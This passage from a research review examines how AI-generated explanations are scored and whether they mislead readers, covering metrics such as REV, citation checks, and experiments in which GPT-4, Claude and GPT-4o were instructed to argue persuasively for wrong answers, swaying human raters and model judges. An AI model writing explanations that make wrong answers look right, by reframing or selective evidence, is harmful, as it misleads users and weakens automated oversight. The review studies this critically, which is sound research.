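Any of these measures can give a good score to a false statement. In the test with knowledge-base sentences, one question was where you would put a car near your house, and the label was "driveway". The sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 on REV, compared with 0.48 for the human explanation that a driveway is a place near the house where a car can go.

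The label can also be wrong. *REV* added random noise to T5's input until the model made mistakes. On the question about doing housework all day, the model changed its answer from "get tired" to "backache", and defined backache as an inability to move in a straight line, forwards or backwards. This false explanation of a wrong answer scored 1.33, almost the same as the 1.36 for its earlier explanation of the correct answer.

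Larger models produced the same pattern. The researchers scored explanations that GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google model, had written before answering CommonsenseQA questions. GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA 59%, but their average REV scores were similar, at 0.92 and 0.99. Each model's scores were also similar for right and wrong answers. The explanations generally supported whatever answer followed, so the scores gave almost no indication of whether that answer was right.

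Rationale Quality avoids part of this problem because it uses the gold label, so an explanation that leads the proxy to a wrong answer gains nothing. But the measure can still reward a false reason for the right answer, such as the claim that the bladder's lining absorbs leftover urine. *REV* and *RORA* list factuality among the things their measures don't cover.

Raters in the REV study were told to ignore wrong answers and logical mistakes in the explanations. Jiang and colleagues told their raters not to judge factuality from their own knowledge. A measure can therefore match these ratings well without being able to tell true explanations from false ones.

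### Checking an explanation against its sources

A program needs a source to check facts against. Most commonsense explanations don't come with one, but fact-checking explanations usually do. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) tested whether the citations in these explanations point to the right evidence.

One study used 100 political claims from the PolitiHop dataset, each with a verdict and a numbered list of evidence passages. One claim was that Facebook would donate a dollar every time someone shared a photograph of a sick boy. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 received the claim, the verdict and some of the evidence, and wrote explanations with citations such as "[9]". People selected the evidence in one condition, and the model selected it in the other.

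The researchers then removed every citation of one passage from the explanation. Annotators read that passage and marked the sentences that ought to cite it. If the citations were accurate, they should have been able to put them back. The score, called F1, combines the share of marked sentences that were correct (precision) with the share of correct sentences that the annotator found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

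If one sentence originally cited the passage, and an annotator marks that sentence and one other, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

Human annotators averaged 0.63 on GPT-4's explanations when people had selected the evidence and 0.74 when GPT-4 had. Scores for the other two models were around 0.5 in both conditions. Part of the shortfall may come from overlap between passages rather than from the explanations. In the Facebook example, one passage says that Facebook doesn't donate money for shares and another says that posts like this are a scam that falsely promises donations, so an annotator could reasonably match either to the same sentence.

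Xing and colleagues also automated the test, which let them check every passage instead of one per claim. They first tried natural language inference models, with the evidence as the premise and each sentence of the explanation as the hypothesis. These agreed poorly with the human annotators, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.29. A sentence that begins "Such posts are typically part of a long-running scam" is hard to judge alone because the previous sentence identifies the posts. GPT-4, which received the whole explanation, reached 0.65. The calculation was generous because it pooled everything any annotator had marked and treated all wrong choices as the same.

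With GPT-4 as the annotator, all citations were accurate in 31% of GPT-4's explanations when people selected the evidence and in 9% when GPT-4 selected it. An F1 of 0.6 was enough to count as accurate. These percentages depend heavily on the annotator. For the same explanations and human-selected evidence, the figure was 66% with GPT-3.5 as the annotator and 19% with a small Mistral model. The number of passages also matters. GPT-4 selected about five passages per claim, while people selected about three. If each passage had the same 70% chance of passing, all three would pass 34% of the time and all five would pass 17% of the time.

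Xing and colleagues conclude that human-selected evidence leads to better explanations. They say their human annotators got a different result because those annotators checked only one passage per claim. But when GPT-4 annotated the same sample, it scored its own explanations at 0.69 with human-selected evidence and 0.62 with machine-selected evidence, the reverse of the human result, and checking more passages can't explain that difference. The conclusion therefore depends on trusting the automatic annotators over the people they were meant to imitate.

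The test measures attribution, not factuality, as Xing and colleagues point out. An explanation could cite every passage correctly and still be false because a passage is out of date, or mislead readers by leaving out contrary evidence. The three models all date from 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurately newer models cite their sources. But the test does catch real sources attached to claims they don't support, which readers rarely have time to look for.

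### Words that point towards or away from an answer

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, looked for evidence in the texts that DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model from China, was given to classify. The model labelled film reviews as positive or negative, sorted news stories by topic and short descriptions by type, such as "album" or "company", and explained each answer. It was right about 97% of the time on the reviews and descriptions, and 85% on the news stories.

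Patil also trained much simpler classifiers on the same tasks, whose weights show how strongly each word or two-word phrase counts for or against each label. He then measured what share of the strongest words on each side appeared in DeepSeek's explanation. The table gives the results for the top five words, using one of his two types of classifier.

| Task | DeepSeek's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
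|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Right | 52% | 12% |
| Descriptions | Wrong | 30% | 21% |
| News | Right | 53% | 15% |
| News | Wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Film reviews | Right | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21% | 20% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones in all three tasks. This pattern, which Patil calls *support-contra asymmetry*, also appeared with the other type of classifier and with the top three or seven words. The words also seem to affect DeepSeek's answers. Its accuracy on the news stories was 85.4% when he removed words at random. It was higher, at 87.7%, when he removed contradicting words, and only slightly lower, at 84.8%, when he removed supporting words.

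Patil describes words as supporting or contradicting "the predicted label", but his detailed method sets their direction by the simple classifier's prediction, not DeepSeek's. Suppose DeepSeek wrongly calls a review negative and mentions the word "boring", while the simple classifier correctly calls the review positive. "Boring" then counts as a contradicting word, although it is a reason for DeepSeek's answer. The asymmetry could therefore mean that DeepSeek gives relevant reasons for its wrong answers, much as GPT-3 and LaMDA did, rather than evidence against them that a careful reader could spot. Measuring the words against DeepSeek's own label would show which interpretation is right.

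Matching words is also a crude method, because it counts "boring" in "The film is never boring" and misses a paraphrase such as "it drags". The gap on film reviews was only seven percentage points, so the measure would be a weak basis for deciding whether any one answer is wrong.

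## Experiments with explanations of wrong answers

In most of the studies so far, raters judged explanations of answers that were right, or that the researchers had told them to treat as right. Such ratings can't show whether readers would approve of an explanation less if the answer were wrong. To test this, researchers have had models defend wrong answers and recorded how people and other language models responded.

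### Right answers that GPT-3 had missed

In the GPT-3 study, Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer the questions, using a prompt without explanations. They then grouped the explanations it had already written by whether its own answer was right. This comparison resembles a test of explanations of wrong answers, but it isn't one. Scores run from -1 to 1, as before.

| Task | GPT-3's own answer | Explanations | Factuality | New information | Label support | Acceptability |
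|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Right | 127 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | 123 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SNLI | Right | 115 | 0.7 | -0.1 | -0.2 | -0.1 |
| SNLI | Wrong | 135 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every explanation in the table is for the gold label. When GPT-3's own answer was wrong, the model was explaining a correct answer it would not have given. The comparison shows whether an explanation's quality depends on the model's own answer being correct, but not whether a model can persuade people that a wrong answer is right.

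On CommonsenseQA, raters accepted about 75% of the explanations whether or not GPT-3 had answered the question correctly, even though label support fell from 0.7 for correct answers to 0.3 for wrong ones. Raters who found new information in an explanation called it relevant about 85% of the time when GPT-3 had answered correctly, and 65% of the time when it hadn't.

This drop exaggerates the loss of support, because raters also found new information more often when GPT-3's own answer was wrong (about 65% of the time, compared with 50%). Multiplying the shares suggests that they found new, relevant information about 42% of the time in each group, while new but irrelevant information rose from roughly 8% of ratings to 23%. Raters also thought the explanations of wrong answers were somewhat less factual but accepted them just as often, possibly because of the lenient rule for acceptability.

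On SNLI, the explanations scored slightly higher for support and acceptability when GPT-3's own answer was wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that the explanations were not faithful enough for real-world use, because GPT-3 could explain answers it hadn't chosen about as well as those it had. They suggest that GPT-3 may have enough information about several options to give a reasonable justification for more than one. That would also let it justify a wrong option. They call for research on explanations of wrong answers because such explanations could mislead users.

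### Models told to defend a wrong answer

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) studied the danger that an explanation makes a wrong answer look right, which they call *adversarial helpfulness*. They took 500 questions from ECQA and chose a "second-best" answer for each, which they considered only slightly worse than the gold label. They then told GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 to convince an audience that this answer was "definitely correct", without acknowledging that any other option was possible.

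Three Mechanical Turk workers rated how convincing each answer was on a scale of 1, 3 or 5, read the explanation, and then rated the answer again. They also judged whether the explanation was factually correct.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Convincing before | Convincing after | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

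All three increases are statistically significant, but two are tiny. Adjacent ratings are two points apart, so Claude's gain of 0.06 is equivalent to about 3 ratings in 100 moving up one step, compared with about 28 in 100 for GPT-4.

GPT-4's larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that it argued better, because the workers who read its explanations started about 0.7 points lower than the others. Workers gave this "before" rating without seeing an explanation, so it should have been about the same for all three models. The GPT-4 group had more room to move up, and still found the wrong answers less convincing at the end than the other workers did.

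The experiment also had no control group. Each person rated the answer before and after reading an argument for it, and might have guessed that the researchers expected the rating to change. A control group that read uninformative explanations would have shown how much of the increase came from such guesses. Ajwani and colleagues mention testing such explanations as future work. They also report that agreement between raters was poor.

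The wrong answers were also fairly plausible. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, with the options Canada, trouble, city, control and water. GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble", which many people would accept without an explanation. An explanation that persuaded people to accept "water" would be more impressive and more worrying.

The factual correctness ratings are more troubling than the increases. Workers rated GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers 4.68 out of 5, so they found little in them that was false. These are only lay judgments, but an example from SNLI shows how accurate statements can support a wrong label. The premise describes two boys throwing pebbles into a body of water, and the hypothesis says that they are doing so. GPT-4 defended the label "neutral" by saying that the hypothesis is accurate but omits details such as the boys' clothes. That is true,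 but in SNLI "neutral" means that the hypothesis might be false, not that it is incomplete.

Ajwani and colleagues call this reframing the question, one of ten persuasive strategies they used GPT-4 Turbo to look for. Reframing appeared in more than 90% of the SNLI explanations. For ECQA, the most common strategy, found in 79% to 90% of explanations, was to make the chosen option look better than the alternatives. About 70% presented facts or evidence selectively.

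These figures don't show that the strategies are signs of a wrong answer. In the prompt, the researchers demanded confidence and asked why the other options were wrong. They also expect to find the same strategies in explanations of correct answers, and they note that people want explanations to be selective.

The researchers also gave the models a puzzle that required tracing a different route through a diagram of linked symbols, as an abstract version of arguing for a different answer. Even GPT-4 failed on nearly half of the diagrams with six-step routes. They infer that persuasive explanations of wrong answers depend on more than logical deduction. This is plausible, but tracing arbitrary symbols has little in common with thinking of reasons why a government might have too much trouble.

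One of their recommendations is to have models give reasons for several alternative answers, so that readers don't see only one side.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

*Arguments that Alter Minds* includes right and wrong answers to the same questions, which allows a much better comparison. Palta and colleagues took 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQa, a dataset about how people feel and behave in everyday situations. For each question, they used the gold label and one randomly chosen wrong option. GPT-4o wrote one argument for each answer and one against it, each up to two sentences long. The researchers instructed it to take the assigned side "no matter what".

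Each rater saw a question with one answer and either one argument or both. Five people rated each combination as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study by the same group. The table gives the average ratings, with the change from the no-argument rating in brackets.

| Questions | Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
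|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | Right | 4.10 | 3.84 (-0.26) | 2.72 (-1.39) | 3.36 (-0.75) |
| Social IQa | Wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 (+0.47) | 1.85 (-0.49) | 2.39 (+0.05) |
| CommonsenseQA | Right | 4.35 | 3.91 (-0.44) | 3.28 (-1.08) | 3.70 (-0.65) |
| CommonsenseQA | Wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 (+0.45) | 1.96 (-0.45) | 2.24 (-0.17) |

Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of right ones, so the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on Social IQa and from 1.94 to 1.05 on CommonsenseQA. The average rating across all answers hides this change, because it rose by only 0.1 on Social IQa and not at all on CommonsenseQA.

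Arguments against right answers had the largest effect. One Social IQa question describes Riley covering their arms with a blanket and asks what Riley needed to do beforehand. The right answer is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o argued that this was implausible because Riley already had the blanket, so getting it "must have already occurred". That is close to an argument for the answer, since the question is about what happened earlier, but the average rating still fell by 3.2 points.

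Right answers usually still scored higher than wrong ones. But an explanation for a wrong answer may also include an argument against the right one, as the prompt used by Ajwani and colleagues required. On Social IQa, wrong answers with an argument in favour averaged 2.81, slightly above the 2.72 for right answers with an argument against. On CommonsenseQA, right answers scored 0.42 points higher in the same comparison. These comparisons are indirect, because nobody saw both answers together.

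Palta and colleagues explain the drop for right answers with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice, that people expect a speaker to say as much as is needed and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", a reader may conclude that it is only plausible. The rating scale may have strengthened this effect, because its midpoint was also labeled "plausible". In one example, GPT-4o wrote that "music room" was a plausible place for a teacher to play the piano to students, and the average rating fell by one point. An argument that called the answer "almost certain" might not have lowered the rating, but the researchers didn't test one.

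The drop could also come from a difference between the two groups of raters. The people who saw no argument took part in an earlier study, so raters were not assigned to the two conditions at random. If the newer raters were more inclined to choose the middle of the scale, ratings of right answers would fall and ratings of wrong answers would rise even if the arguments persuaded no one. Palta and colleagues reply that arguments against wrong answers lowered ratings that were already low, which a general drift to the middle can't explain. Such a drift could still explain some of the change after arguments in favour. Comparing arguments for with arguments against avoids the problem, because both sets of ratings are new. The same wrong answers scored about 0.9 points higher when people read an argument for them than when they read one against, so the arguments clearly influenced people.

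The statistical tests leave a similar doubt, because each reported test covers right and wrong answers together. None of them directly tests the rise for wrong answers or the fall for right ones. For each dataset, Palta and colleagues compared the spread of ratings with and without each kind of argument. Five of the six comparisons were significant (p ≤ 0.001), and the exception was arguments in favour on Social IQa (p = 0.069).

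The researchers also report an anchoring effect, based on the finding that answers with higher initial ratings rose less or fell more. But the change is calculated from the initial rating, so if an answer happened to get unusually generous ratings at first, its rating would tend to fall the next time even without anchoring.

Rating a wrong answer higher after reading an argument for it can be reasonable, because the argument may point out a circumstance the reader hadn't considered, such as that a dropped glass might bounce if it landed on a trampoline. An increase from 2.3 to 2.8 on this scale is a move from "technically possible" towards "plausible", which is still far from believing the answer. Testing whether explanations lead people to choose wrong answers requires a different experiment, in which people answer the questions themselves.

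The condition with both arguments is close to what Ajwani and colleagues recommend. Scores for wrong answers barely rose on Social IQa and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA, so showing both sides protected readers against one-sided arguments for wrong answers. But scores for right answers fell by about 0.7 points, which left readers less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than with no argument.

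### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models instead of human raters because the models are faster and cheaper. If these judges rate well-explained mistakes favorably, tests that rely on them will overestimate how good the tested model is.

Ajwani and colleagues repeated their survey with three open models, Vicuna, WizardLM and Mixtral, as judges. On the ECQA questions, Vicuna's average rating of the wrong answers rose from 1.64 to 3.01 after it read the explanations, and WizardLM's rose from 3.35 to 3.70. Mixtral's didn't change significantly. In the published table, each judge's average rating after reading the explanations is the same to two decimal places whether GPT-4, Claude or GPT-3.5 wrote them. Either the table contains an error or the judges' ratings depended on the presence of an explanation and hardly at all on its content. The models' ratings also didn't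 correlate significantly with people's.

Palta and colleagues' tests of 17 models provide better evidence. Arguments in favour of wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. Unlike people, the models also rated right answers higher after an argument in favour. In one question, Quinn moves to a new house for a job, and the wrong answer is that he will want to "reload his things". GPT-4o argued that this could be part of unpacking. After reading the argument, people lowered their ratings by 1.2 points, while the models raised theirs by about 1.

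The comparison with people may not be entirely fair, because the prompt told the models to consider the argument, and part of the change in their ratings may come from following that instruction. Eight of the models were also made by OpenAI, like GPT-4o, and models can favour text that resembles their own. Arguments against an answer lowered the OpenAI models' ratings more than those of the other nine. But the other models also raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.8 to 0.9 points after arguments in favour, so a preference for similar text can't be the main cause.

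Judges might do better if they could check an answer against evidence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that accept images and text. The judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The 180 questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly.

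The researchers kept each answer the same and changed only the text that came with it. They used three kinds of supporting explanation: a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written with its answer, and arguments rewritten with 41 persuasive techniques, from flattery to threats. The vacuous control was generic text about "carefully examining the image" that would fit any question, and the mismatched control was an explanation taken from another question in the same field.

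| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous control | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched control | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Even without explanations, the judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and they rejected fewer still when given any of the supporting explanations. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a supporting explanation led it to accept that answer 36% to 39% of the time.

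The judges also rejected fewer right answers, so Cai and colleagues needed to separate two possible changes. A judge may become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may simply become readier to accept any answer. They used *signal detection theory*, which measures these separately:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

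Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A higher d′ means that the judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a lower c means that the judge accepts answers more readily. The averages in the table give a d′ of 0.54 and a c of −0.46 with no explanation, and a d′ of 0.61 and a c of −0.84 with a plain justification. With the justification, the judges could tell right from wrong about as well as without it, but they accepted more answers of both kinds. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated d′ and c for each judge and averaged the results.

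This change is easy to miss in the overall accuracy score, which fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. The judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more right ones, which offset most of the loss in accuracy.

In the controls, adding text wasn't enough to make judges approve an answer. Vacuous text made them slightly stricter, and mismatched explanations made them reject more than half of the right answers. But the vacuous text Cai and colleagues used never mentioned the answer, so their control doesn't show how judges would treat an explanation that restates the question with the answer filled in.

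Persuasive language made little difference either. Threats and dense information were at opposite ends of a scale of persuasive rhetoric, but they reduced the rejection of wrong answers by similar amounts. Across all 41 techniques, a technique's position on the scale did not correlate with the size of its effect. At least for model judges, this counts against Ajwani and colleagues' suggestion that blocking a limited set of persuasive strategies could largely solve the problem.

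The judges seem to have treated label support as evidence that the answer was right. Cai and colleagues used a natural language inference model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain justifications averaged 0.70, mismatched explanations 0.03 and vacuous text almost 0. Label leakage may account for some of the high score, since explanations often name the answer. But people also rated a sample of the texts on how well each one worked as reasoning for its answer, whether or not the answer was right. They gave the step-by-step and persuasive explanations about 4.5 out of 5, and the controls 1.9. An explanation that argues well for a wrong answer can therefore win approval and also score highly for label support.

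Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions they can answer correctly, though less easily. On 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93% of the time on average. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers shown without an explanation and about 77% of those shown with a persuasive one. On the main questions, two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw supporting explanations. But on a separate set of questions about objects in pictures, Luna accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher settings.

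Compared with explanations alone, telling judges to work out their own answer first raised the average rejection of wrong answers by 13%, and telling them to be conservative raised it by 25%. The effect varied widely between models. The conservative instruction increased rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 percentage points for one version of Google's Gemma 3 but reduced it by 1 point for one version of InternVL3.5.

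## Tests of whether explanations help people answer correctly

People can find an explanation convincing and still get the question wrong. Palta and colleagues recorded how plausible people found an answer after reading an argument about it, but did not require them to choose an answer. Researchers can test human utility directly by having people answer questions with and without an explanation and counting how many they get right in each case.

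### Answers before and after an explanation

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, defined utility by how people's answers change. Mechanical Turk workers answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. Five workers took each question, and the majority's answer counted. The researchers called an explanation:

- *useful* if the answer was wrong before and right after,
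- *not useful* if the answer was wrong after, whatever it had been before,
- *unsure* if the answer was right both times, since the workers may not have needed any help.

Joshi and colleagues used StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They avoided CommonsenseQA and natural language inference because people were already better at them than models were. The explanations came from GPT-3 and two versions of T5, and each model explained its own answer, whether it was right or wrong.

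| Questions | Model | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | All three | 17.83% | 35.00% | 47.16% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-3 | 20.30% | 25.76% | 53.93% |
| StrategyQA | T5-3B | 18.12% | 35.15% | 46.72% |
| StrategyQA | T5-Large | 15.06% | 44.10% | 40.82% |
| OpenBookQA | All three | 15.26% | 54.88% | 29.85% |

On both sets, fewer than one in five explanations were useful, and far more were "not useful". Joshi and colleagues describe this second group as misleading, but it also includes cases where people started with a wrong answer and kept it. The net effect on accuracy is the share of useful explanations minus the share that turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the published figures don't include the latter. On StrategyQA, the explanations could have changed accuracy by anything from a gain of almost 18 percentage points, if they misled nobody, to a loss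 of 17 points, if everyone in the "not useful" group had started with the right answer.

The figure for useful explanations is also hard to interpret. Someone who guessed twice on a true-or-false question would go from wrong to right a quarter of the time, which is more often than these workers did. Before reading the StrategyQA explanations, workers agreed very little (an alpha of 0.18), as they would if many of them were guessing. A control group that answered twice without reading an explanation would have shown how often answers change by chance. After workers read the explanations, agreement rose to between 0.24 and 0.47, depending on the model, so the explanations seem to have moved people towards the same answers, though not always the right ones.

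The instructions may have added to this effect. In one worked example, a person is asked whether surgery can prevent an existential crisis. They answer "no", read that surgery "can help people find meaning in their lives", and change their answer to "yes". Workers who followed this example might have accepted weak explanations that they would otherwise have ignored.

A model's own accuracy was a poor predictor of how much its explanations helped people. T5-Large answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and GPT-3 answered 60%, but people were right 56% of the time after reading T5-Large's explanations and 74% after reading GPT-3's (the sums of the "useful" and "unsure" columns). Joshi and colleagues also found almost no relationship between an explanation's utility and its similarity to the human-written one for the same question.

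An explanation can be false and still useful in this sense. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, and the correct answer is yes. The model wrote that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The movement dates from the early twentieth century, but the explanation counted as useful because workers who had answered "no" switched to "yes".

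### The qualities of useful explanations

Joshi and colleagues then asked which qualities were linked to utility on StrategyQA. Raters judged whether each explanation had eight properties, including whether it was factually valid, concise, new, and associated with the model's label (much the same as label support). The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how each property affected the chance that people would answer correctly after reading the explanation. It allowed for differences between questions and language models, and for whether people had been right beforehand.

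No single property made much difference. The estimated chance of success, converted from log odds to a probability, was 37% for concise explanations and 33% for the rest. It was 33% for explanations with new information and 37% for those without. New information seemed to help only in combination with other qualities, especially conciseness, perhaps because a new fact helps readers when it is to the point and distracts them when it isn't. But the published uncertainty around each of these combined effects is larger than the effect itself, and the people who rated the properties agreed only weakly. The paper's summary, that conciseness and novelty correlate with utility, is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

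Label association made almost no difference (35% with or without it). Joshi and colleagues point out that the label may be wrong, and an explanation that supports a wrong label leads the reader to a wrong answer. Support could therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, and the average would not show either effect. Comparing explanations of right answers with explanations of wrong ones would test this.

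The pair of properties with the largest positive estimate was good grammar and label leakage, which means that the explanation gives away the answer. A reader can get a question right by copying that answer without learning anything. To test whether people had learned something they could use elsewhere, Joshi and colleagues gave them new questions along with the explanation of the original one. Some of the new questions reversed the answer. For example, "Can the Moscow Kremlin fit inside Disney Land?" became "Is the Moscow Kremlin bigger than Disney Land?", which changed the answer from "yes" to "no", so copying the original answer would be wrong.

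People were right on 68% of the reversed questions when the original explanation had been useful, and on 39% when it had not. This suggests that some useful explanations did more than give away the answer. But on questions that needed similar reasoning about a different subject, people were right 46% of the time even with useful explanations, which is no better than guessing. Joshi and colleagues report that people still did better than on their first attempts at these questions, and they later built a training score based on whether explanations help people answer related questions.

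### Explanations compared with search results

The readers in that study saw only an explanation, but someone checking a claim in everyday life could read the sources instead. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared reading explanations with reading sources. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game-like dataset in which people had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other players.

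One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, as they might with a search engine. A third saw each claim with a verdict on whether it was true and a short explanation, both generated by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with the same paragraphs as input.

| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
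| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People took less than half as long with explanations as with the retrieved paragraphs, and their overall accuracy was about the same. But the explanations helped when ChatGPT was right and did substantial harm when it was wrong. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people would have done better with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the retrieved paragraphs, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The 35% figure is rough because each person saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, but the fall in accuracy is large.

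Si and colleagues tried two ways to reduce people's over-reliance on wrong explanations. One was to show a *contrastive explanation*, in which ChatGPT gave an argument that the claim was true alongside an argument that it was false. The other was to show the explanation together with the paragraphs. Both significantly reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did.

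The contrastive version may have succeeded partly because people who saw both arguments did not see ChatGPT's own verdict, so they could not simply defer to it. The two arguments could also differ visibly in quality. For example, one claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The argument against it included a count of 14 known moons as evidence against "more than 13", a mistake that readers could notice without knowing any astronomy.

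### Persuasive explanations and reliance

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, and a better model gives fewer wrong explanations for people to follow. But this doesn't mean people use a newer model's explanations more wisely. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with GPT-4o and 320 people. Half predicted whether students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. After some practice, each participant judged 20 cases. They saw a table of facts about each case and GPT-4o's prediction, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

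Marusich and colleagues showed one group GPT-4o's prediction alone, while the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. They had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow GPT-4o more often and be less accurate.

Neither hypothesis held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed GPT-4o significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but the increases for the two persuasive versions weren't significant. The extremely persuasive explanation increased reliance less than the milder versions did, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

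People who read explanations followed GPT-4o more often, but their accuracy did not improve, even though GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time. An unplanned analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests that this was because much of the extra reliance came on cases where GPT-4o was wrong, which left these people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. That result needs confirmation. In contrast, Cai and colleagues found that model judges became more likely to accept any answer but still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about as well.

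The explanations didn't save time either. People took longest to decide after an extremely persuasive one, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. Explanations saved time in the experiment by Si and colleagues because the alternative was reading ten paragraphs of Wikipedia, but an explanation takes longer to read than a one-word prediction.

### Whether readers can check an explanation

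Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the model's answer. In their view, most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation says.

The theory fits the study of student grades and incomes well. An explanation there might be that a student will probably pass because they study for five to ten hours a week and have never failed a class. Both facts were already in the table, and the explanation can't show whether the student did pass. The argument about Neptune's moons, by contrast, contains a mistake that anyone can check by comparing two numbers.

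Checking takes time, however, which limits how much even a verifiable explanation can help. Readers in the Si study saved time by not reading the paragraphs. If they had read all ten to check ChatGPT's explanation, they would have had little need for it, which may be why showing both was no better than showing the paragraphs alone. An explanation saves effort safely only if checking it is easier than working out the answer, for instance because it points to the sentence that settles the question.

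Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome, where following a wrong answer is always a mistake, and judging it by strategy, where the question is whether following the model was sensible given how often it is right. In the Si study, ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so someone who accepted every verdict would have been more accurate than the average reader of the explanations (74%) or of the paragraphs (73%). Judged by strategy, the crowdworkers who trusted ChatGPT acted sensibly, although they couldn't have known its accuracy. This supports trusting the verdicts, but doesn't show that the explanations helped.

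More recently, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight claims. Each claim came with a verdict from a mid-sized open model, the model's stated certainty, and two evidence documents that participants could open with a click. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right about half of them.

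People accepted the model's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, but the share was higher in the group without explanations (83%) than in the two groups with them (55% and 57%).

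This is encouraging for Fok and Weld's theory but doesn't test it directly, because every group had the evidence and the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without it. Participants also faced a different choice, between "use AI prediction" and "do more research", and the second option is always a safe reply to a doubtful claim. In pilot sessions, the researchers asked whether the claim was true or false, and people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model. The results therefore describe when people accept advice, and can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures in the Si study.

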